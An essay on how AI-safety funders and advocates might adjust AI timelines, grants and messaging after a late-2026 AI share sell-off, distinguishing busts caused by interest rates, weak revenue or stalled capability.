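In late 2025 one effective altruist asked the movement to reconsider whether AGI is near. After FTX collapsed, many people in the movement had asked themselves what they had got wrong. The writer hoped they would do the same when the AI bubble burst, or preferably before.

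The writer warned against two ways of avoiding the question. Believers could reinterpret their failed predictions as essentially correct, perhaps by claiming that labs had held their models back for safety reasons. Or they could postpone the predicted date by a year every year, as Elon Musk has done with self-driving cars. One revision is reasonable, but after several, a forecaster should start the forecast again.

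The writer argued that AGI was far off, citing a survey in which 76 percent of AI experts thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. A reader replied that most experts could give that answer and still think the chance was 10 percent or more, which would be enough to justify what effective altruists spend on AI. Others answered that even a 10 percent chance would not by itself justify the spending, because the same money could reduce the risk of nuclear war, and some AI safety strategies, such as racing China, might increase the danger.

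A crash is a poor test of these beliefs, because prices can collapse while models keep improving. The writer also thought progress was weaker than people in the movement believed, and METR's later findings count against that. But the warning about excuses is a good one, and a forecaster can guard against them by writing down in advance what would change her mind. If she wrote in December 2026 that she expected a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, she could also write how far she would lengthen her timelines if none had arrived, whatever happened to share prices.

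### Matching the response to the cause

Todd, Ellen and Leicht each have a particular kind of bust in mind, and their advice fits some causes of a bust better than others. Funders and advocates can usually tell these causes apart roughly by looking at more than AI share prices.

| Observation | Higher interest rates | Weak revenue | Stalled capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in fast-growing companies outside AI | Fall as well | Change little | Change little |
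| Customers' use of AI | Keeps growing | Flattens, or moves to cheaper models | Flattens at most labs |
| New models from several labs | Clearly better than the last | Clearly better than the last | Hardly better, despite more compute |

If interest rates caused the bust, a funder should keep her AI timelines unchanged until companies cut their spending on chips, and then lengthen them only to account for the lost compute. The danger is about the same, but donors are poorer, so each remaining dollar probably does more good. She should draw on reserves to keep up her grants. Advocates can say that borrowing became more expensive and then point to the models' test results, which do not depend on the market.

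The response to weak revenue should depend on whether it affects one lab or all of them. *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from about $18 billion in the second. OpenAI's sales then stalled in the autumn, but weak sales at one lab are little reason to change a forecast about AI. If customers of every lab were canceling because AI agents did not work, the funder should lengthen her timelines, and advocates who had predicted mass unemployment within a year or two should withdraw that prediction.

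A lab that is short of revenue may also release models too early, so a bust is a good time to pay for independent testing. If labs lay off researchers, safety groups could hire some of them. Ellen's plan has its best chance during a bust, because the companies would have less money for lobbying while existing models continued to harm people who might join a coalition.

A stall in capability should change plans the most. It is good evidence only if several labs release disappointing models while their compute is still growing, and if the models disappoint on real work as well as on benchmarks where earlier models already scored near the maximum. If labs stall after losing funding, the cause may be a lack of chips, and a funder could wait for the first models trained after money returns before drawing conclusions about the technology.

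After a real stall, a funder should spread her spending over more years. She could move money from emergency work on the next generation of models to training researchers, basic research and laws that take a long time to pass. Any AI shares she held as a mission hedge would probably have lost much of their value, but the hedge would be working as intended, because the need for her money would be less urgent too. Advocates should admit that their short forecasts were wrong before their opponents point it out. They can still argue that dangerous AI may come later, as a careful observer would have done in 1974.

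The sell-off of late 2026 appears to reflect expensive borrowing and weak sales at OpenAI, not a general stall. Funders therefore have no good reason to cut safety work, and advocates have no reason to go quiet. But the sell-off does give donors with Anthropic shares a reason to sell some of them when the restrictions end in the spring. Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold more than $280 million of shares the day after the listing, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. If the seven founders own equal stakes, each of the two sold only about 1.4 percent of their holding. A donor who has promised a safety group three years of salaries could sell enough to cover them and keep the rest as a hedge.
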